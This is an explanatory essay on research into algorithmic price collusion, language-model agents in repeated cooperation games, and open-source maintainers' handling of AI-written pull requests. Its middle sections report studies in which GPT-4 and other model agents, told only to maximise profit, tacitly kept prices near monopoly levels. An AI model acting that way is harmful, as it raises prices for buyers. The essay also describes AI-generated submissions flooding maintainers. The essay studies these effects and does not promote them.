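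But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, following earlier work by Epivent and Lambin, found that the same thing happens after a price rise. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and reproduced the original result that a one-round cut was unprofitable, in 92 per cent of pairs. They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival still lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both returned to their earlier prices. In nine pairs out of ten, the algorithms eventually reached the same outcome from every possible combination of prices. Some of this happens simply because the tables are small. Pairs of algorithms with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

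An algorithm that reacts to every disturbance can still deter price cuts, because a firm that loses money by cutting its price has reason not to, whatever triggered the reaction. The more damaging result is that a firm could profit from leaving the high price, though only by following a plan over many rounds that its own algorithm never tried. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best strategy against each trained algorithm, allowing for all its reactions, and found that it earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the strategy the algorithm's partner had learned. This comparison resembles policy regret, because it includes the rival's reactions to the alternative strategy.

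Calvano and colleagues had concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit their trained algorithms. About half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and the average loss from not playing the best reply was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only one-step improvements. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap between the two results. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to be sure, but the learned reactions probably deter simple price cuts and leave more elaborate ones profitable.

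The algorithms also depend heavily on the partners they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. As the algorithms kept learning, it recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, prices stayed near the competitive level. Each algorithm responds only to the previous round, but its table contains the results of hundreds of thousands of rounds with one rival, and most of those results are useless against a new one.

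Training with a forgiving partner also prepares an algorithm poorly for an unforgiving one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso placed the trained algorithms in a market with a grim-trigger rival that began by charging a high price. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut the rival and set off a permanent price war.

### German petrol stations

It is hard to know how far these simulations apply to real markets. Q-learning needs so many rounds that it could take years to settle, even at a few minutes per round. Firms rarely disclose what their software does, although *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

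The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not observe which stations bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks, according to a summary of the accepted version by team members Clark and Ershov (2023). About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

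Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, on the theory that headquarters help their stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15 per cent, so a station that had earned 10 cents per litre would now earn 11.5. An early working paper by Assad and her co-authors had put the increase at 9 per cent.

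Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent. If the gains had come only from better demand prediction, a lone adopter or a local monopolist should have benefited too. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise, so a station that expected this had little to gain from cutting its price.

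Yet immediate matching could be an ordinary rule in the software, and the data do not show whether the algorithms learned it. The data also do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, and a shared supplier might coordinate their prices centrally. Researchers cannot force a station to cut its price to see whether the cut would be profitable, as Calvano and colleagues did with their algorithms. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any station or software firm.

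### Language models that worry about price wars

Language models do not need years of training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same two-firm market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

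The agents soon charged more than the competitive price of 1.47, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. Agents told not to do anything to undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits, and some priced above the monopoly level. When another prompt reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, the average price was 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model, and the average price was 1.79.

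Fish and colleagues looked for motives in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affects prices, they rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, deleted its insights and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. When they instead inserted plans to undercut the competitor, prices fell by about as much. Since they deleted the insights in both cases, the opposite results suggest that the content of the plans made the difference.

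Price wars seem less dangerous than feared. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt lowered its own next price by only about 0.01 on average, and about half of that reduction lasted into the following round. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with reward and punishment. But a rival that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.60 for one round gains about 0.03, and a reaction of this size would cost it only about 0.02 in later rounds. Unless the agents respond much more strongly to large cuts than to small ones, their retaliation would not deter a rival that had measured it.

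The agents' patience may also matter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient agents priced above the competitive level, by 22 per cent when based on DeepSeek-R1 and 57 per cent when based on GPT-5-mini. Short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents priced 29 per cent below it. But Fish and colleagues found almost no change when they told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Those agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

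Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four firms, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with as little reasoning as possible. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The profit gains below come from markets where all four firms used the same model, and the other columns cover mixed markets too:

| Model | Profit gain | Rounds in which the agent's notes mention a "price war" | Cuts its price after a new undercut, rounds 2–30 | The same, after round 30 |
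|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 4% | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 26% | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 53% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 4% | 23% | 30% |

The figure for GPT-5 nano is negative because its agents' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so high that they lost customers, and not because the agents competed. DeepSeek agents wrote about price wars most often and had the most of them, with half their markets ending near the competitive price. Claude agents hardly mentioned price wars and kept prices high. How often a model's agents mention price wars is therefore a poor guide to how well they avoid them.

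In mixed markets, Gemini agents held prices up but did not profit most from it. They opened at 3.00 in every run and settled at the highest prices, while their rivals charged a few cents less and sold more. Claude and Gemini agents reacted to about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds but only about a fifth after that. A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Such a cut might well have been profitable once rivals had mostly stopped reacting, but by then Claude agents changed their prices in only 3 per cent of rounds and Gemini agents in 8 per cent.

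## Language-model agents that see the record of past rounds

When language models set prices, their cooperation harms buyers. Researchers have also had them play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which cooperation benefits everyone. A language model's parameters stay the same from round to round. Before each move it receives the rules and a list of past moves, and that list is its only record of earlier rounds. Whoever runs the agent decides how long the list is.

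### The first experiments

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection, much like a grim-trigger player. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a partner that defected once and then cooperated nine times would earn at most 3 points against such a player. It would have earned 20 if both had cooperated in every round.

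GPT-4 may have kept defecting for a reason other than retaliation. It had been told how many rounds there would be, and the argument that undermines the chain store's threats implies that it should defect throughout. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect only once, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. Its partner would then have lost only one point by defecting once, finishing with 19.

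Other models of that period were more forgiving. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were lenient towards opponents that defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with an opponent that never defected, but cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds with any other. Its play matched grim trigger more closely than any other standard strategy.

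However, forgiveness couldn't help in these games, because a random opponent doesn't react to the model's moves. If the opponent cooperates 90 per cent of the time regardless, always cooperating earns 1.8 per round on average and always defecting earns 2.8. Llama 3 therefore played better than the two lenient models, though their leniency might have helped with a partner that responds.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. But Fontana and colleagues also noticed that the length of the record of past rounds could matter. They had Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected. When the model saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. When it saw the whole game, it stopped cooperating after five to ten rounds but then gradually resumed, and after round 50 it cooperated fully.

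### From two visible rounds to eighty

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents saw. Each of seven openly available models played four games with copies of itself. A game lasted up to 500 rounds, and the agents knew that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. They were told to maximize their total payoff in the long run. Before each move, an agent saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out its reasoning.

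One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. The others were:

- The public goods game, in which three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it gets 2 points extra and the other player loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
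- The trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In every game, defecting is tempting but leaves everyone worse off if all do it. With the prisoner's dilemma on the scale used so far, the payoffs per round are:

| Game | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates | Most a lone defector can get |
|---|---|---|---|
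| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Public goods game | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These examples give the percentage of cooperative moves:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
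| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The agents needed some memory to cooperate, because without it they could neither reward nor punish. Where long histories were harmful, cooperation usually peaked at five visible rounds or fewer. GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.89 with two visible rounds to 1.14 with 80, not far above the average of 1 that two constant defectors earn.

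Cooperation fell by more than half in 11 of the 18 cases when the number of visible past rounds rose from two to 80. Some of the other cases were mild, and Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game hardly changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round as long as they could see at least one past round. Cooperation collapsed only for GPT-OSS-20B, while Mistral-7B's fell from 97 to 85 per cent.

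If two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they then take turns defecting. Each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2, and a second accident can lead to constant defection by both. Liu and colleagues think long histories make such patterns harder to escape, because the agents keep seeing every act of retaliation. In one trust game, a Gemma-3-12B agent that saw 80 rounds of history wrote in round 256 that its partner consistently defected and that it would do the same. Its partner was a copy of the same model and may well have reasoned the same way.

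### Rewriting the record

A long list might confuse a model simply because it is long. To test this, Liu and colleagues always showed the agents 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares the percentage of cooperative moves with the results for real histories:

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
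|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

The lists in the last two columns are the same length, so their content must account for the difference. The effect wore off as the share of real rounds grew. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 12 per cent of the time.

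The invented records also increased cooperation beyond the effect of hiding past defections. All five models cooperated more after 78 invented good rounds and two real ones than after the two real rounds alone. A long memory may therefore help an agent that has behaved well from the start, much as it helps the chain store.

In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented histories that mixed rounds of mutual defection with rounds of mutual cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3 per cent after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in both cases, so defections in the history do not stop every model from cooperating.

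When one player in the trust game saw two past rounds and the other saw 80, the player with the longer memory cooperated less in all five models tested. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the player with the short memory cooperated 32 per cent of the time and the player with the long memory 4 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that one agent with a long memory can spread distrust through a group, but their public goods results don't fully support this. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less when one or two of the three players had long memories, but Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated slightly more, at 89 and 90 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when all three had short memories.

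### Thinking about the future

The agents' written reasoning gives a clue to why they stopped cooperating. When GPT-OSS-20B could see 80 past rounds, it used words such as "trust" and "mutual" less than half as often as when it could see two, but it used words such as "betray" and "risk" about as often. Across all models, agents also wrote more about the future in settings where cooperation was stable. We can't tell from these counts whether the language changed before cooperation broke down or after, since an agent that has been defecting for 80 rounds has little reason to write about mutual trust.

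Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to 99.9 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. The improvement in the two games it was not trained on suggests that it learned more than which label to choose.

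The trained model might still have learned simply to cooperate. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98 per cent of such reasoning ended in cooperation. The results also come from copies of the model playing each other. A model that always cooperates does very well with its copies but has no defence against a partner that defects, and the experiment doesn't show whether this model would still retaliate.

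Written reasoning sometimes reduced cooperation. In the trust game with 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its move, but in 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned in writing first. Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most for each model, but other results point the opposite way. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it. Without reasoning, it cooperated in 79 per cent of rounds when it saw three past rounds, but in none when it saw two or five. Such jumps look more like sensitivity to the wording of the prompt than like a strategy.

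Most of these results come from copies of one model, which tend to behave alike, so they are weak evidence of how two different models would interact. Each setting was also run only three times, and results could vary widely between runs. Llama-4-Scout-17B's 46 per cent in the public goods game, for example, has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

### The same partner or a visible record

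Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had different models play each other in the same four games. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each agent's instructions were to maximize its own points. The researchers compared single encounters with five other arrangements:

- **Same partners:** the agents play together repeatedly and see the last three rounds.
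- **Changing partners with a plain record:** each agent meets random partners and sees what happened in their recent rounds.
- **Changing partners with an extended record:** the agent also sees the recent rounds of its partners' earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediator:** an agent can let a third party choose its move, following a plan that everyone knows.
- **Contract:** the agents can agree on payments that depend on how each of them plays.

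For each game, the researchers put average payoffs on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The next table gives the averages over all models:

| Arrangement | All four games, scale 0 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma, points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 | 1.10 |
| Same partners | 0.59 | 1.77 |
| Changing partners, plain record | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| Changing partners, extended record | 0.23 | 1.36 |
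| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.83 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.84 |

Agents that kept the same partners achieved nearly twice as much of the possible gain as agents that changed partners and saw the new partners' records. With the plain record, agents achieved two-thirds of the possible gain in the trust game but only 4 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. Groups of three had difficulty even when the partners stayed the same, achieving about a third of the possible gain in the public goods game.

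Public records may work badly because the models punished bad records heavily but gave little reward for good ones. With changing partners, they cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against an agent that had just defected. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, most models also defected at least half the time in the first round, so they often started with poor records.

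### Why more detail did not help

In theory, an extended record should support cooperation better than a plain one. Suppose agent A defects against B because B has cheated others. A plain record shows only that A defected, so the next partner may punish A for punishing B. An extended record also shows what B did, so the next partner can see that A had a good reason. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the extended record can support cooperation in an equilibrium where every punishment is in the punisher's own interest, if agents can see far enough back and are patient enough.

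Yet average payoffs were lower with the extended record in all four games. The models may have failed to trace who had wronged whom, and Tewolde and colleagues note that people also tend to judge others by simpler rules. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the extended record led to higher average payoffs in two of five settings. With two visible rounds, for example, the average was 1.54 points with the extended record and 1.49 with the plain one. It is safer to conclude that the extra detail brought no clear benefit than that it did harm.

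The number of visible rounds made no consistent difference with the same partners, but the researchers tried only two, three and four. They also ran 15 rounds and gave each round 80 per cent of the weight of the one before, so the first five rounds made up about 70 per cent of the score. A slow decline like the one in *The Memory Curse* would hardly affect this score.

### Contracts and mediators

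Contracts and mediators can work even if the agents meet only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract might require any player who defects to pay the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does and whatever either did before.

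A mediator might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player who hands over theirs if the other refuses. A player who refuses then gets at most 1, while one who joins gets 2 if the other joins too.

Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for each player, whatever the other did. The agents usually accepted the winning contract, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand over their decision to a mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators on average.

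Contracts can also leave an agent worse off. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation, so payments under the contracts must have shifted points between agents. In business, somebody would also have to enforce the contract, and the parties would have to agree on who had broken it.

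The advantage of mediators and contracts over repeated play shrank when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned more. After 1,000 steps, the average on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.99 in repeated play and 1.00 with mediators or contracts. In single encounters it fell to 0.02. Models that cooperated successfully became more common, but no model changed. A counterpart's mistakes therefore matter less if most users have already abandoned the models that make them.

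### Gossip between agents

An agent may also learn about a stranger from what others write about it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied this mainly with a donation game. In each round, two agents are paired at random, and one of them can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with a different partner.

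Suppose an agent can receive donations only as long as it has never refused to give one. If it gives, it loses c now and gains b in the next round, which is worth γb now, where γ is the discount factor. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. But other agents have to know who refused. Zhu and colleagues prove that in an endless game where only the two agents involved see the donor's move, nobody gives in equilibrium. If the recipient tells everyone what happened, donations can occur in equilibrium, though an equilibrium without them still exists.

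In the experiments, the recipient wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones expressing degrees of approval or disapproval. Later donors could read these messages and compare them with their own experience. Without this gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 36 per cent. Across eight models and several kinds of games, including a simulated market, Zhu and colleagues found that gossip consistently increased cooperation. The agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them, and cooperation continued despite some untruthful messages.

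Replacing the messages with simple good-or-bad labels did not work as well. This may be consistent with the finding that extended records brought no benefit, because a message can include a judgement, such as that a refusal was unfair, while the models in *CoopEval* had to work this out from a list of moves. The games and models also differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Gossip makes mistakes more damaging in one respect, because it can stop an offender from getting a fresh start with a new partner. The rule in the proof is as strict as grim trigger, because one refusal ends all future donations. The experiments with persistent defectors don't show whether language models would treat a single lapse as harshly.

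### After one error

Of these experiments, only the old one with GPT-4 isolated a single defection by a partner that then cooperated. The others measured average cooperation, which does not separate accidental defections from deliberate ones or from retaliation. Still, they suggest that a deployed agent should expect a hostile response in the round after it defects. Later responses may depend on how much of the record its counterpart sees.

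For example, suppose a counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma refuses to cooperate as long as it can see any defection by the agent, but cooperates otherwise. After an error, the agent can make amends by cooperating at a payoff of 0 until the error drops off the list. Or it can give up and defect for ever at a payoff of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, which matches the 99 per cent chance of another round in *The Memory Curse*, the two options are worth:

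| Rounds the counterpart sees | Make amends | Give up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 194 | 100 |
| 20 | 164 | 100 |
| 80 | 90 | 100 |

Making amends is worthwhile only if the counterpart sees at most 68 rounds. With a longer list of past rounds, even a patient agent has no reason to repair the relationship, although both sides would be better off if it did. Real models are less strict, but the example shows how a longer list can turn a recoverable error into a permanent one. The agent also has to avoid retaliating in the meantime, since each new defection would restart the count. It usually can't see how long its counterpart's list is.

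An explanation might help more than patience. GPT-4 forgave its partner once the researchers told it that the partner could make mistakes, but a counterpart may be less willing to believe the same excuse from the agent that benefits from it. In most of these games the agents couldn't send each other messages, so they couldn't apologize or offer compensation, as a firm would after paying late.

In single encounters, the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the 2025 models in *CoopEval* almost always defected. When the partner stayed the same in the prisoner's dilemma, all six models averaged between 1.70 and 1.82 points. The newer models seem to cooperate because it benefits them, not out of general kindness. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated when their reputation made it worthwhile and held back otherwise.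 Such a counterpart might forgive an error if it expects to gain from future dealings, but it has little reason to be generous to an agent it won't meet again.

Greater capability doesn't reliably prevent long histories from reducing cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B held up better than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation in the trust game still fell from 93 to 7 per cent. The newest models tested here date from 2025, and laboratories have released stronger ones since. A firm could test a current model by forcing an agent to defect once, as Calvano and colleagues did with price cuts, and comparing the rest of the game with an undisturbed one. It would have to repeat the test with different lengths of visible history, since a model that forgives a defection with ten rounds visible may not do so with 80.

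## Open-source maintainers who judge AI contributions by sender

Language models playing a repeated game can usually see what their partners did in earlier rounds, but volunteers who maintain open-source software often know much less about a stranger who sends them code. In 2026 many maintainers began to judge code partly by whether AI seemed to have written it, because so much of the AI-written code they had already received was poor.

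Anyone may read open-source software and suggest changes. On GitHub, the largest website for hosting these projects, an outsider suggests a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer, who is often unpaid, reviews the request and either merges it into the project or closes it.

### Quick to write, slow to review

According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026), developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026, but a person still takes about as long to review one. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub argued that the effort of contributing used to protect trust. Someone who had spent a weekend on a change had usually tested it, but with an AI agent the same person can send ten untested changes in an hour.

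The curl project, which develops a program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people for reporting security flaws. It ended the payments in late January 2026 after a flood of low-quality reports, many of them AI-written. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a specialist platform, to GitHub. Less than a month later, project leader Daniel Stenberg reversed the move to GitHub, which he called a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026). The project could end the payments without identifying which reports were AI-written, but doing so also took the reward away from people who had been reporting real flaws.

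GitHub's new controls are similarly broad. In February, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that maintainers could switch off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can already change the project's code. In June GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Requests from a person's AI agent count towards that person's cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. The cap stays until a maintainer removes it, whereas GitHub's older "interaction limits" restrict some users only temporarily. An AI-generated Pipeline Mag article, *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), reports that maintainers have also been able to exempt accounts that have reached a certain age or had enough requests merged since October.

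The maintainers GitHub quotes are pleased with the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says it has made people want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which distributes software for Mac and Linux computers, says enthusiastic users were already sending too many near-identical requests before AI made the problem worse.

How much a cap restricts a careful contributor depends on how quickly maintainers respond. With a cap of two open requests, a contributor can submit about 100 a year if each review takes a week, but only four if each request waits six months.

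### From disclosure to a ban

Many projects also have rules about AI itself. Most of the examples below come from *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). Schmalbach, a software developer, describes the rule at Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) covers Flue and tldraw.

| Project | Rule |
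|---|---|
| freqtrade | Contributors must disclose their use of AI |
| typescript-eslint | AI may write the code, but a person must write the description |
| Kubernetes | A person must test, understand and explain the change, and answer reviewers personally |
| transformers | No AI in a first contribution |
| click | No generative AI at all |
| Codeberg, a hosting site | No contributions generated by language models |
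| Flue, tldraw | No pull requests from outsiders |

Flue and tldraw turn outsiders away partly because their requests are usually AI-generated, but the maintainers have their own agents write changes. They evidently accept AI-written code when they control the agent and know what it was asked to do.

A ban on AI-written work is hard to enforce because maintainers often have to guess whether AI wrote the code. It also gives contributors a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, only 14 per cent of contributors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked.

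### What happened to 1,786 pull requests

"Slop" is a common word for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Maintainers often add it to the title of an unwanted pull request or attach it as a label, so Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for "slop" and similar terms. They found 1,959 pull requests and removed 173 false matches by hand. The remaining 1,786 came from 1,074 accounts and went to only 76 of the projects. Two projects, transformers and click, received 42 per cent of them.

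The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed close to that level in June and July. Some of the rise may reflect the spread of the word "slop", and the search missed projects that use other words or none.

Some 97.9 per cent of the requests ended without a merge, half of these within about six and a half hours. Maintainers did about 90 per cent of the closing, bots 6 per cent and the contributors themselves 4 per cent. Only 11 requests led to a merge. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85 per cent of pull requests. The typical request in both studies changed two files. Maintainers had usually labelled the requests in the newer sample because they already considered them bad, and AI-assisted work that they liked never entered it, so the 97.9 per cent figure is not a failure rate for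 AI-written code.

Raskin and colleagues also classified the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing a request. The table groups these reasons by topic. A request can have more than one reason.

| What the reason concerned | Times maintainers gave it | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself | 669 | Makes no sense (122), pointless (92), duplicates another request (76) |
| Who or what produced it | 356 | Breaks the project's AI policy (141), "looks AI" (117), the author's profile (82) |
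| The contributor's conduct | 136 | Ignored the general guidelines (88), never replied (20) |
| No reason given | 439 | |

Complaints about the proposed change were almost twice as common as complaints about its origin, so maintainers do not judge by sender alone. However, Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may decide by instinct and give a more respectable reason afterwards. About a quarter of the requests received no reason, most of them in the two largest projects. Bots gave "looks AI" as a reason another 54 times. In transformers, a bot flags new accounts and accounts that copy unusually many projects within a day, which it can do without examining the code.

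The study does not measure how this affects new human contributors. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may mistake beginners' poor work for AI output. Only 4.1 per cent of contributors protested, and some insisted they had not used AI. The low rate could mean that such mistakes are rare, but beginners whose first attempt is labelled "slop" may also leave without arguing.

Another study they cite, of 294 projects, found that merge rates fell in 2025, and fell more for one-time contributors than for others. Maintainers may have become harsher towards newcomers, or one-time contributors may now send worse code.

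### How a group keeps its bad name

The economist Jean Tirole studied this kind of distrust in 1996. In his model, outsiders see each group member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge them by the group's collective reputation. Some members always behave well, some always behave badly, and the rest behave well only when it benefits them.

A simplified example shows how one bad period can do lasting damage. Suppose 100 people contribute code with the help of AI agents. Forty always test it, 30 never do, and the other 30 test it only if that benefits them. Maintainers recognize half of the careless contributors from their track records and turn them away. They give everyone else a full review only if at least 70 per cent of that group is careful.

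| | The 30 test their code | The 30 do not test it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful contributors | 70 | 40 |
| Careless contributors whom maintainers do not recognize | 15 | 30 |
| Careful share of those without a known bad record | 82% | 57% |
| Do maintainers give full reviews? | Yes | No |

Either situation can last. When maintainers give full reviews, a contributor who tests code keeps getting them. When maintainers review nobody properly, testing brings no benefit, so the 30 have no reason to start.

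Now suppose the 30 used to test their code, but all stop for a year because a new tool makes it tempting to skip testing. This leaves them with bad records, which maintainers may discover however well they behave later. Good conduct therefore benefits them less than before, so they may well keep submitting untested code. Maintainers can't tell a newcomer from an older contributor whose bad record they have missed, so they distrust both.

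Replacing members helps only slowly. Suppose a tenth of the contributors leave each year, the newcomers are the same mix of people, and all those who could go either way decide to test their code. The share of careful contributors would still take about six years to reach 70 per cent. A newcomer has roughly an even chance of staying that long, and testing brings no reward in the meantime. If newcomers therefore skip testing too, recovery never begins. Tirole concluded that new members can suffer for an "original sin" of their elders long after the elders have left.

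A single careful agent can do little about this. If one of the 30 starts testing its code, the share of careful contributors rises by about one percentage point, and maintainers still refuse full reviews. The chain store could expect to benefit from every fight because entrants judged it by its own record. Here, a contributor that tests its code does all the extra work itself but shares any small gain in trust with the whole group.

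Better information would have more effect than one agent's good conduct. If maintainers recognized 80 per cent of the careless contributors instead of half, 77 per cent of the contributors they didn't recognize would be careful, even while the 30 skipped testing. Maintainers would then have reason to give full reviews immediately, which is an argument for formal record systems for agents.

AI agents may improve faster than the people in Tirole's model, because developers can replace an old AI model with a better one. If half the group changed every year, the recovery in the example would take about one year, provided maintainers noticed the improvement. Unlike the people in Tirole's model, contributors can also escape the group's reputation by hiding their use of AI. But as more of them do so, maintainers have more reason to suspect everyone whose code looks AI-written, including people who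 wrote it themselves.

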